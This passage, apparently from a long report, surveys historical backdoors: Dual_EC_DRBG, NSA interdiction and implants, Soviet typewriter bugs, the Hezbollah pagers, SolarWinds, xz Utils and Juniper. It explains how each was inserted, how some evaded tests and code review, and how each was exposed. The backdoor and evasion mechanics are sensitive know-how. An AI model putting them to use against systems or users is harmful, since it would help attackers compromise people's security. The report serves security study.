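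Certicom did not draw attention to its discovery. Brown later said that he had tried to publicize the possibility, "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a 2006 paper. The American patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense, which could have asked for secrecy but recommended against it in February 2006. The full application appeared online that July. The NSA also recommended against secrecy for a later filing, but only in April 2007, when secrecy would have achieved little.

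Ferguson raised the problem with the ANSI group in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices using them to qualify for government certification. It said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. Kelsey says the committee did not see the backdoor as a real threat, and at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. The committee kept those points and added instructions for generating new ones.

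In practice that option was worth very little. NIST's text recommended against using it, and a product had to use the original points to be certified under FIPS 140-2, the government's security standard for encryption modules. Companies that wanted to sell encryption to the federal government needed that certification. (The network-equipment maker Juniper did use its own Q from 2008, and intruders later replaced it with theirs.)

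### The bias results

NIST had a second chance to fix the generator in the spring of 2006, when cryptographers reported a different flaw. In March, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the output was more biased than its designers had admitted. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, at Eindhoven University of Technology, published an improved attack and called the generator insecure.

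The bias comes from dropping too few bits. For any 240-bit output, there are 65,536 ways to fill in the missing bits, of which on average half give points on the curve. The number typically varies by around 128 from one output to another, so some outputs are about 0.4 percent more likely than they should be. Gjøsteen thought the practical impact was modest. He objected because the generator's mathematical basis was supposed to be its main advantage, and a much faster design without such a basis would not have been allowed this flaw.

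Dropping half the bits would have made the bias negligible. It would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker would have had to guess 128 missing bits instead of 16. Bernstein and colleagues note that NIST did not make the change, although it was still editing the document in May and had acted on other late comments. NIST published the standard in June with Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved generators.

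### The talk of August 2007

Shumow and Ferguson presented the backdoor in a short talk at Crypto, an annual cryptography conference. On one slide, they wrote in capital letters that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor. They did not know how Q was chosen, so they could not tell whether the designer knew *e*. They recommended dropping more bits and generating a new random Q each time.

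The security writer Bruce Schneier publicized the warning that November and advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers and would therefore not withdraw the algorithm. Such evidence would have been hard to find, because someone who knew *e* could have used it by listening to ordinary traffic, without leaving a trace.

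By then NIST had revised the standard in a way that helped an attacker. Products could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state *s* before each request. In the 2006 version this often broke the backdoor, because an attacker who had worked out *s*P still did not know *s*. In March 2007 NIST added a step that replaced *s* with x(*s*P) at the end of every request. The attacker could compute x(*s*P), and so had to guess only the extra data.

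The official purpose of the extra step was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have done this without helping an attacker. But the revision seems to have had little practical effect, since none of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues carried out depended on it.

### The Snowden reports and NIST's withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published stories, based on documents from Edward Snowden, about BULLRUN, the NSA's programme to defeat encryption. The New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found in 2007. It also reported that the agency had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, privately calling the effort "a challenge in finesse".

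The stories also described the SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project, a $250-million-a-year effort to make commercial products exploitable, partly by inserting vulnerabilities and shaping standards. That budget covered far more than Dual_EC_DRBG, so it gives little indication of what the generator cost.

NIST told everyone to stop using the generator that same month, reopened the standard for comment, and removed Dual_EC_DRBG from it in 2015. By then, an outside review had found "procedural weaknesses" in how NIST came to include it, according to NIST's announcement. Kelsey says the committee knew about both the bias and the possible backdoor while drafting the standard, and that its changes fixed neither.

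### How it became the default at RSA

NIST's list of validated products showed Dual_EC_DRBG in dozens of commercial encryption libraries, which are packages of code that other companies build into their software. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used it, because even with every known speedup it was about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the standard, and experts had been publicly criticizing it since 2006.

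Dual_EC_DRBG was the default in BSAFE, a widely used library from the American company RSA Security, so developers who didn't choose a random number generator would have got it automatically. In *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors*, Heninger dates RSA's decision to 2004, two years before NIST's standard was final. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that in September 2013 RSA warned developers to stop using the default.

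In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred or default option in BSAFE. Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, responded in a February 2014 speech that RSA's market for encryption tools was increasingly limited to the federal government and companies selling to it, and that using the algorithm as a default had let RSA meet government certification requirements.

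Coviello's explanation may explain why RSA offered Dual_EC_DRBG, but it does not explain well why RSA made it the default. The standard had three other approved generators, all much faster. If Heninger's date is right, RSA also made its choice before NIST had a finished standard to certify products against. However, the reported payment does not show that RSA knew about a backdoor. RSA may have thought it was doing a large customer a favour by supporting an odd but harmless algorithm.

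### Attacking real connections

The basic attack needs a long enough piece of output, and it was unclear whether real products revealed one. Checkoway and colleagues tested this on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. When a browser connects, the server sends an unencrypted session identifier of up to 32 bytes and an unencrypted value containing 28 random bytes. The server also generates a secret number that the two sides use to agree on a key. If Dual_EC_DRBG produces all of this random data, an eavesdropper may be able to recover the generator's state from the public values and compute the secret number.

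The researchers examined four libraries: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and a government-certified version of OpenSSL. They didn't know *e* for the official points, so they replaced those points with their own in each library and attacked the connections it made. Before attacking OpenSSL, they had to fix a bug that shut the generator down as soon as it started. The table gives the longest each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors.

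| Library | What the attacker has to guess | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits, and where the block starts | about 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with an earlier connection recorded | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, with one connection only | about 34 bits | 183 minutes |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number and counter known | 16 bits, and the time in microseconds | about 1 second |
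| Repaired OpenSSL, only counter known | the same, and the process number | 83 minutes |

Small programming decisions account for most of these differences. The C version of BSAFE saved leftover random bytes for the next request, so the session identifier and the random value formed one continuous stretch of output. The Java version did not generate its session identifier this way, which left the attacker with only 28 bytes. The attacker then had to guess four missing bytes instead of the two missing from a full block, which took about 65,000 times as many guesses.

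SChannel altered part of its session identifier before sending it, which slowed attacks on a single connection. But it reused the same secret number for up to two hours, so one successful attack could decrypt every connection that used that number in that time. OpenSSL mixed the time, a counter and the process ID into each request. If the attacker did not know the counter, the attack could require a great deal of computation.

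For the other libraries, Checkoway and colleagues estimated that a typical attack used between $0.00001 and $1 of electricity. The attack also worked on connections recorded years earlier. If the server signed its messages with DSA or ECDSA, two common methods, a single broken connection could also reveal its long-term signing key and let the attacker impersonate the server.

The study found less evidence that ordinary websites were exposed. The Java version of BSAFE left a recognisable mark in its connections, and the study reports finding it on 386 out of 8 million servers in one part of the paper and 720 out of about 22 million in another. The counts exclude servers using the C version, which left no such mark by default, and equipment that a scan of web servers would miss. SChannel was far more common, but it did not use Dual_EC_DRBG by default.

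The researchers also found code in BSAFE for Java for a proposed addition to TLS called Extended Random, though it was switched off in the version they had. Extended Random would have made each side send more random bytes, reducing an attack that needed about 2³¹ steps to about 2¹⁵. An NSA employee had co-written the proposal in 2008, and the Defense Department had requested and paid for it. The stated reason was that longer random values were needed for "cryptographic parity", a phrase the proposal did not define.

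Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014), a page by researchers who named their site after the NSA programme, gives two possible explanations for the change. Either the NSA wrongly believed it improved security, or the agency wanted to make the backdoor easier to use. The researchers found no way that it improved security. But Checkoway and colleagues had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with Extended Random switched on, so it may have made little practical difference.

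### Whether the NSA held the number

The mathematics shows that *e* exists and that whoever made the points could have known it. According to Kelsey, the points came from the NSA. Checkoway and colleagues showed that someone who knew *e* could use it against real software. But none of this proves that the NSA kept *e* or used it. Heninger wrote in 2021 that there was still no way to prove that the standard had a backdoor.

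Publishing *e* would prove that someone holds the key, because anyone could multiply it by Q and check that the answer was P. The NSA has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't know *e*. It could have avoided the suspicion by hashing a public string to get Q, but according to Johnson's email, it specifically ruled out that kind of approach.

Richard George, a senior NSA official until 2011, gave an innocent explanation in a talk in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and had told the standards committee that nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow. According to George, the agency needed its own parameters in the standard, but others could use whatever parameters they liked. He also said nobody had met his challenge to critics to make their own parameters and show that the attack worked in real life, but Checkoway and colleagues had published such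 a demonstration the month before.

George's account could explain why the NSA wanted its points in an American standard, but not why the agency would have paid RSA to make such a slow generator the default for other people, or why certified products could not use other points. It also fits badly with the leaked memos as the New York Times described them. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that the NSA held *e*. The case that it used *e* is weaker, because it rests mostly on the agency's motive and its apparent effort to get the generator adopted. Heninger's timeline includes no confirmed example of the NSA decrypting anything this way.

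The closest thing to an official apology came in early 2015, when Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former director of research, wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the agency should have stopped supporting the algorithm as soon as researchers found the potential for a trapdoor. He called its failure to do so "regrettable". He did not say whether the NSA knew *e*. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* reports that an NSA spokesperson later said Wertheimer had retired before submitting the article, so it is unclear whether he was speaking for the agency.

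## How do agencies tamper with equipment and software on the way to the buyer?

With hardware, an agency intercepts a shipment, opens it, adds an implant and sends it on. With software, the attacker breaks into the supplier's systems or wins its developers' trust, and customers then install the tampered code themselves as an ordinary update. Unlike the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor, which relied on mathematics, these operations relied more on getting access to the product before delivery.

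### Opening the parcel

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA article by the head of the agency's Access and Target Development branch that leaked in 2014, describes a practice called interdiction. The NSA intercepts servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to a target and redirects them to a secret location. There, staff from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit, install a beacon in each device, repack it and send it on. Once the device is running on the target's network, the beacon contacts the NSA, and operators can use the connection to explore the network and add other tools.

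The writer's example is equipment bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which planned to use it in the country's internet backbone. Several months passed before the beacon made contact. TAO then discovered that the company's mobile-phone network, which the NSA had never got into, ran over the same backbone. The agency could now automatically collect records of who had phoned whom and where they were. From there it got into the records of other mobile networks in the region, and into a switch that gave it the content of targets' calls.

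The writer calls such operations some of the most productive in TAO. The writer is a branch chief praising the branch's own work, and the article gives no figures for how many shipments the NSA opened or how many beacons never made contact. But the reasoning is plausible. A well-defended organisation concentrates on protecting its connections to the outside world, and a router that arrives with a beacon in it is already past those defences.

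Somebody also has to find the right box and send it on before the customer gets suspicious. The NSA article credits unnamed partners in other intelligence agencies with helping. The NSA also has its own field staff. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) reports that NSA agents work in the field with the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon, and describes a programme called Target Exploitation, or TAREX, which uses human agents to support signals intelligence.

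### The ANT catalogue

An NSA division called ANT advertised its implants to the rest of the agency in a catalogue, which the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed in December 2013. Transcend Media Service's *Shopping for Spy Gear*, a repost of the magazine's report, describes the catalogue as 50 pages long, with prices ranging from free to $250,000. Someone other than Snowden may have leaked it, because the journalist James Bamford searched Snowden's files and found no mention of the catalogue.

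These six entries from NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) give an idea of the range:

| Implant | What it does | Status in 2008 | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEITYBOUNCE | Reinstalls spying software on Dell servers when they start up | Deployed | $0 |
| JETPLOW | Keeps another implant running on Cisco firewalls | Widely deployed | $0 |
| RAGEMASTER | Sits in a monitor cable and lets a nearby radar operator see the screen | Operational | $30 |
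| FIREWALK | Copies and injects network traffic by radio from inside a network socket | Prototype | about $10,700, in batches of 50 |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | Hides a radio in a USB plug, to reach computers with no internet connection | Due January 2009 | about $20,300, in batches of 50 |
| DROPOUTJEEP | Takes files, messages and location from an iPhone and can switch on its microphone | In development | $0 |

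A unit cost of $0 means only that another copy of a program is free. It excludes the cost of writing the program and getting it into the target's machine, which may have been the expensive part. The catalogue also lists both widely used tools and tools that did not work yet, so it is a poor guide to how many machines the NSA had tampered with.

Interdiction was one of several ways the NSA installed implants. The agency could install DEITYBOUNCE over a network or during interdiction, when someone with no technical training could install it with a USB stick. The NSA used the internet to send another implant to routers made by the Chinese company Huawei.

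Much of the engineering went into making implants survive software updates and reinstallation. Several sit in the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer before the operating system loads, so replacing the operating system does not remove them. IRONCHEF, an implant for certain HP servers, adds hardware with its own radio link. If the owner deletes the spying software, NSA operators can use that link to find out why and reinstall it.

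The tools also needed upkeep. FEEDTROUGH, a tool for Juniper firewalls, worked only with the operating-system versions in its database, so each new release from Juniper meant more work for the NSA.

### Cisco's response

Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (2014) included a photograph that apparently showed NSA employees with boxes of Cisco equipment. Cisco replied in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy*, which eWeek's *Cisco CEO Chambers Asks Obama to Curb NSA Surveillance* attributes to the company's general counsel, Mark Chandler. He denied that Cisco helped any government weaken its products. He also argued that because Cisco obeyed American limits on exports to certain customers and destinations, it should be able to count on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries.

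Two days later Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama asking for "rules of the road" on surveillance. He warned that the allegations, if true, would hurt sales of American networking equipment worldwide (Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*).

By March 2015, Cisco was shipping equipment for its most worried customers to unrelated addresses. John Stewart, Cisco's security chief, said in The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) that an agency that did not know which router was going to which customer would have to tamper with all of them. Some customers collected their equipment from the distributor in person. Stewart did not claim that these measures guaranteed protection, and an agency that had obtained the order itself would not need the address.

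Cisco had also searched its routers for spy chips and found none, but Stewart said the company did not know what an NSA implant might look like, so the search is only weak evidence that the routers had no implants. Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, thought people had not begun to understand the long-term damage to the American technology industry.

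### The typewriters in Moscow

The United States had been the target of this kind of operation 30 years earlier. From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence read what staff typed on 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 in the American embassy in Moscow and three in the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA history based partly on interviews with the people involved, describes how the operation worked.

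A Selectric typewriter prints with a metal ball that has the characters on its surface. Each key moves a different combination of small metal arms, which turn and tilt the ball into position. Soviet technicians replaced six of these arms with non-magnetic ones that had a strong magnet in the tip. They also replaced a metal support bar running along the machine with one that looked solid but contained sensors and a transmitter.

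The sensors picked up the moving magnets, and the circuit turned each combination into a four-bit code. It stored up to eight codes, then sent them in a very short radio burst to a nearby listening post. Four bits allow only 16 codes, far fewer than the characters on a typewriter, so some characters presumably shared a code. The bug also missed the space bar and the hyphen, because neither moved the ball. NSA analysts concluded that the Soviets could probably still have recovered the text, because some sequences of letters are much more likely than others.

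Maneki thinks the Soviet intelligence service most likely fitted the bugs while customs officials had the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit one in half an hour. The Soviet Union banned electric typewriters for its own classified work and sent the manual ones to its embassies only in diplomatic pouches, which the host country's customs may not open.

The designers apparently knew how American inspectors worked. They put the signal in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, where it was hard to notice, and could switch the bugs off remotely when an inspection team arrived. In 1978 a technician examined the embassy's typewriters but X-rayed only the motor and power supply parts. The bugs of that period ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. Inspectors also found an antenna in an embassy chimney that year but never worked out what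 it was for.

The Americans started a proper search only after the NSA learned, in August 1983, that an ally had found a bug in its own embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the bugged machine as a teleprinter. President Reagan approved the NSA's plan, Project GUNMAN, in February 1984. The ambassador, Arthur Hartman, learned of the project from a handwritten note that NSA staff brought him. He announced an upgrade of embassy communications to explain the new equipment. The NSA replaced almost everything that plugged into a wall and took about 11 tons of material back to Maryland. To stop the Soviets tampering with the replacements, it used staples with microscopic markings, bags it believed the Soviets could not copy, and sensors that recorded when anyone opened a trailer.

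On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, a discovery the technician put down to luck. X-rays of the whole machine showed circuits inside a metal bar. Six of the 44 typewriters in that shipment had bugs, and inspectors found ten more bugged typewriters in the field.

Nobody could establish what the Soviets had learned. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not tell which offices had used the bugged machines. Maneki still calls the typewriters a lucrative source. That seems likely after eight years of Soviet access, though Maneki infers it from that access rather than from any list of stolen documents.

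### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. Hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The Lebanese government counted 42 dead, including at least 12 civilians, and thousands wounded. An American official said Israel had told the United States it was responsible (Michigan Public, 2024). That November, a spokesman for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the pager operation.

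The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Its founder, Hsu Ching-kuang, said he had only licensed the name to a Hungarian firm, BAC Consulting, and that the pagers contained a chip his company did not use. According to Fortune (2024), reporters found little more at BAC's Budapest address than a sheet of paper with its name on it. The New York Times reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two other shell companies served to hide the connection. DW, the German broadcaster, cites a Hungarian report that a Bulgarian company had supplied the pagers and BAC had only signed the contract. The chain of sale was therefore unclear in the first days.

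If the New York Times is right, Israeli intelligence supplied these goods itself, so nobody had to intercept them. The CIA and the BND also acted as the supplier through Crypto AG, but they had bought an established company with a good name. The Israelis had to borrow a brand and make up a history for a new, oddly bulky product. A Reuters review of web archives, published by The Jerusalem Post, found that they created fake online shops, pages and posts about it in case Hezbollah checked.

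The pagers also had to pass a physical inspection. Dawn's *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), which carries the same Reuters investigation, describes a small explosive charge inside the battery and a detonator that X-rays did not show. Those details come from photographs and one Lebanese source. The pagers had reached Lebanon at the start of the year, so Hezbollah's members carried them for months. The explosives could be used only once, whereas an eavesdropping implant can stay useful until someone finds it.

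### The Supermicro story

Tampering in the factory would let an agency compromise far more machines than intercepting parcels would. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had tampered with server motherboards from Supermicro, an American company whose subcontractors built them in China. According to the magazine's anonymous sources, tiny added chips gave the operatives access to equipment at almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

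Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

Bloomberg's allegation that China planted such a chip remains unconfirmed. The NSA's own catalogue suggests that the chip is technically feasible, but that is not evidence that China did it. If the operation had been as large as Bloomberg reported, many companies would have had the evidence, and it is odd that none of it has surfaced.

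### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. Its build system turns source code into the finished product. Intruders got into SolarWinds' network in 2019 and that autumn tested whether they could make harmless changes to Orion unnoticed. In early 2020 they added a backdoor.

The attackers ran a program on SolarWinds' build system that waited for Orion to be built, swapped one source file for a tampered copy, and restored the original afterwards. A programmer who checked the source code later would not have found the change. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual. A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot reveal tampering before the signing. The same is true of a signed file of AI model weights.

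SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then sent the intruders basic details of the network it was in so they could choose which victims to pursue. In February 2021 the White House said they had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds later said that fewer than 100 customers had been hacked through the backdoor. By either count, the intruders pursued less than one percent of the organisations they could have entered.

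The security company FireEye, itself a victim, exposed the operation in December 2020. In April 2021, the US government formally attributed it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied involvement. The US government did not publish all its evidence, but Britain and other allies supported the attribution.

### xz Utils

The attacker in the xz Utils case became one of the suppliers. xz Utils is a free set of data-compression tools that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which had little or no other history online, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in help. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the authority to publish new versions.

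In February 2024, after a little over two years of mostly ordinary work, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. The hidden code was in files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it were in the release package but not in the public source repository, where other developers were most likely to look. On some Linux systems, the code altered the program that administrators use to log in remotely, so that whoever held a particular secret key could run commands on the machine. After the backdoor was discovered, other people could study it but not use it, which made it another NOBUS design that relies on a key.

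A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating slow logins. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Many security researchers suspect a state because the work took patience and skill, but a capable criminal group could also have done it, and no public evidence settles the question.

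### What the operations needed

Some of the positions these attackers used were much harder to get than others. The Soviet Union already controlled the customs officials who handled an embassy's freight. The NSA needed access to shipments and people who could handle them. Jia Tan needed an email address and two years of competent programming, so a state has less of an advantage in that kind of operation.

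An attacker can also choose targets either before or after tampering. The NSA chose first, so few people ever had a doctored router they could examine. The SolarWinds intruders gave thousands of organisations the backdoor and then chose which to exploit. They didn't need to know in advance who would install Orion, but their code also ended up on networks they had no interest in, where an alert administrator might have found it. The xz Utils attacker could have gained access to a very large number of servers and might have chosen among them later.

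The typewriters probably had the most advanced engineering. Their circuits included a type of memory that NSA engineers had never seen, and fitting everything inside a metal bar took exceptional skill. But the physics was ordinary, and so was the idea of reading a machine's moving parts. RAGEMASTER, a $30 device in the NSA's catalogue, also relied on an old principle. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador a carved Great Seal containing a microphone that worked only when someone outside aimed a radio beam at it. RAGEMASTER used a radar beam in much the same way.

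The pagers may have needed a new kind of detonator, if Reuters' source is right, but the rest of that operation was manufacturing and false paperwork. The firmware implants required long study of particular Dell, Cisco and Juniper products, and the SolarWinds intruders had to learn how one company built its software. Based on public evidence, neither needed a scientific discovery. The xz Utils backdoor used a standard digital-signature method that cryptographers had already published, and its author's most unusual effort was the two years spent earning Collin's trust.

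## How were these backdoors discovered, and who else exploited them?

Leaks, insiders, odd malfunctions and outside researchers exposed most of the known backdoors, and routine testing exposed hardly any. Other parties could exploit some of them because no secret key protected them. One backdoor did have a key, but an intruder replaced it.

That happened in 2012 to the American company Juniper Networks, whose firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2004, someone switched on a dormant wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek mobile network and tapped the prime minister's phone. The table lists both alongside the earlier cases but leaves out the Supermicro story, which nobody has confirmed.

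| Case | In use | What exposed it | Would routine testing have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG machines | 1950s to 2000s | Insiders from 1977, then a leak in 2020 | No. Swiss specialists examined one and could not tell |
| Soviet typewriter bugs | About 1976 to 1984 | An ally's discovery, then X-rays of whole machines | No. An inspection in 1978 X-rayed the wrong parts |
| Vodafone Greece | August 2004 to March 2005 | Anomaly: undelivered text messages | Probably not. The software hid from standard checks |
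| Dual_EC_DRBG | In standards from 2005 to 2015 | Outside analysis by 2007, then a leak in 2013 | No. Tests could show a slight bias but not the backdoor |
| NSA router and server implants | By 2008, end unknown | Leaks in 2013 and 2014 | Unknown. Cisco looked for spy chips and found none |
| Juniper's altered Q | 2012 to 2015 | The company's own code review | Not by testing the output, but comparing versions of the source code could have |
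| SolarWinds Orion | 2020 | A victim, the security company FireEye | No. The source code looked clean and the signature was valid |
| xz Utils | February to March 2024 | Anomaly: slow logins | Possibly, by comparing the release with the public source code |
| Hezbollah's pagers | Early 2024 to September 2024 | The attackers set them off | Reportedly not. X-rays did not show the detonator |

None of the nine backdoors was discovered because a product failed a standard test. The closest case was Juniper's, which a code review found, but only three years after the tampering.

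The backdoors at Vodafone Greece, SolarWinds and xz Utils ran extra software on busy systems, and all three lasted less than a year. Weaknesses in the encryption itself lasted longer, from three years at Juniper to decades at Crypto AG. This makes sense, because extra software can delay a login or lose a message, while a badly chosen number changes nothing a user would notice. The CIA and the BND required Crypto AG's rigged algorithms to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error, according to a Washington Post report that Heninger quotes.

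Nine cases are too few to support much more than that. The typewriters also don't fit the pattern well, since they sent out radio signals and still went unnoticed for about eight years.

### Juniper's second generator

Juniper's NetScreen devices combined a firewall, which controls the traffic entering a network, with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between sites, such as two offices of one company. Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, in October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson had publicly explained the possible backdoor.

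Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the Pentagon, a major customer, had tied some future contracts to the algorithm. Its sources were a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, who said the company knew about the suspected backdoor. The Pentagon declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

Juniper took two precautions. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and it used Dual_EC_DRBG only to supply starting values to an older generator called X9.31. An eavesdropper would then see only the output of X9.31, which is useless for the attack. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study that reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS, found that X9.31 never ran in the default configuration.

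The program was supposed to work in two stages. First, Dual_EC_DRBG produced 32 bytes, 8 for X9.31's starting value and 24 for its key. X9.31 was then supposed to run four times, adding 8 bytes to a storage area each time, until a counter reached 32. But the first stage used the same counter and left it at 32, so the program skipped the second stage. The first stage had also put its output in the same storage area, so the device used 32 bytes of raw Dual_EC_DRBG output as its random numbers.

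This bug was easy to miss. Several experienced researchers who suspected a mistake in that routine read it without seeing the bug before one of them, Willem Pinckaers, found it. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS for government use with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 was not running.

### How the attack became practical

Raw output is useful to an eavesdropper only if enough of it appears on the network. When two VPN devices connect, each normally sends the other an unencrypted nonce, a random value meant to be used once. Before 2008, ScreenOS sent 20-byte nonces. Even if those bytes had been raw Dual_EC_DRBG output, an attacker would have had to guess the other 12 bytes of the x-coordinate, which have 2⁹⁶ possible values. The 2008 version sent 32 bytes, 30 of them from a single x-coordinate, which left 2 bytes to guess, or 65,536 possible values. Most VPN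 devices use 20 bytes, and the researchers knew of no cryptographic advantage in using more.

The order in which the device generated its numbers also mattered, because an attacker who recovers the generator's state can compute later outputs but not earlier ones. To decrypt a connection using only that connection's traffic, the attacker therefore needs the device to generate the nonce before the secret number used to agree on a key. The main part of the code appears to generate the secret number first, but the 2008 version also began preparing nonces in advance, before it prepared the secret numbers. In a typical case, the first four outputs after the device started became nonces and the next two became secret numbers. The first connection would use output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret number, so an attacker who saw the nonce could calculate the secret.

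All of these changes came in the same release, and as far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made them. Each change would have helped a saboteur, but a counter shared by mistake is an ordinary bug, and preparing numbers in advance makes connections faster. Juniper has not explained how it designed the new system or chose its Q.

The researchers bought a NetScreen device and replaced Q with one whose secret number they knew. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each using only its own recorded traffic. Some other configurations would have been harder to attack. With the older version of the connection protocol, a strong shared password could still protect the traffic, and one less direct authentication method stopped the attack because it encrypted the nonces.

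### The intruder's Q

By August 2012 someone had got into Juniper's source code and changed Q. ScreenOS included a self-test that ran the generator on a fixed input and compared the output with a stored value, so the intruder changed that value too. Devices running the altered code passed the test, and their output looked as random as before.

Until then, anyone who knew the secret number behind Juniper's Q could have decrypted the traffic, though we don't know whether anyone did. Afterwards, only someone who knew the number behind the new Q, presumably the intruder, could decrypt it. Juniper distributed the altered software to its customers as official releases.

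The April 2013 release contained a separate backdoor. It was a fixed password, disguised as debugging code, that gave administrator access to anyone who logged in with it. Bloomberg's sources say the hackers added it in 2014, but the release date is more reliable.

After the Snowden leaks, Juniper told customers in October 2013 that they were safe because ScreenOS used the company's own Q and passed the output through X9.31. Neither statement was true by then. Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that a code review had found "unauthorized code". Its first repair restored the original Q but left Dual_EC_DRBG in place. It promised to remove the generator only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

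When Juniper disclosed the problem, it had received no reports of anyone exploiting it, according to Fortune (2015). The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody exploited it, because Juniper warned customers that they had no way to tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic.

### Who changed it

Early suspicion over the Juniper backdoor fell on the NSA or a partner such as Britain or Israel, though Russia and China were also possibilities, according to a press account excerpted in OODA Loop's *Researchers Solve Juniper Backdoor Mystery; Signs Point to NSA*. Unnamed American officials told reporters they did not believe US intelligence was responsible.

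Bloomberg later attributed the changes to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document that its reporters reviewed. Juniper had detected break-ins in 2012 and 2014 but thought the hackers only wanted trade secrets. In 2012 it learned that they had stolen the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. It did not realise that they soon came back, reached the server where the company prepared new releases, and changed Q.

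Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible, without naming the country. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed arbitrary accusations without conclusive evidence. Some caution is warranted because Bloomberg also published the unconfirmed Supermicro story. But the tampering at Juniper is certain, and only the intruder's identity depends on Bloomberg's sources. Chinese responsibility seems likely but is not proven.

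### Did the intruder rely on published research?

Juniper is the strongest historical case for thinking that open research helped a state plant a backdoor. In 2012, five years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, an intruder changed Q, the number they had warned about. An intruder who had seen their work would have known what to look for in the stolen source code and how to make a replacement Q.

The five-year gap between Shumow and Ferguson's talk and the attack is not strong evidence that the intruder learned from the talk. Juniper did not add Dual_EC_DRBG until October 2008, so any attack on its version had to come after the talk. The gap would have been the same if the intruder had never heard of their work.

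A state agency might also have found the weakness on its own. Brown and Vanstone had found it by January 2005 from the draft standard, so good cryptographers could find it without inside information. If the intruder worked for the NSA or one of its close partners, they might already have known what the talk disclosed.

Even with the published work, the intruder still had to get into Juniper's network, alter a release without the company noticing, and establish that ScreenOS sent out raw output. The stolen source code would have been more useful for that last step than any paper, because researchers publicly explained the failure of X9.31 only after Juniper's announcement in 2015.

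The intruder had probably read the 2007 work, which was well known among cryptographers by 2012. We can't say whether it gave them uplift without knowing what they could have done on their own. Nobody has published the intruder's notes or tools, and even if the link to APT 5 were confirmed, we still wouldn't know whether its cryptographers learned about Q from a conference talk or worked it out themselves. The talk may have saved them months of work or only confirmed what they already knew.

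### The Greek wiretaps

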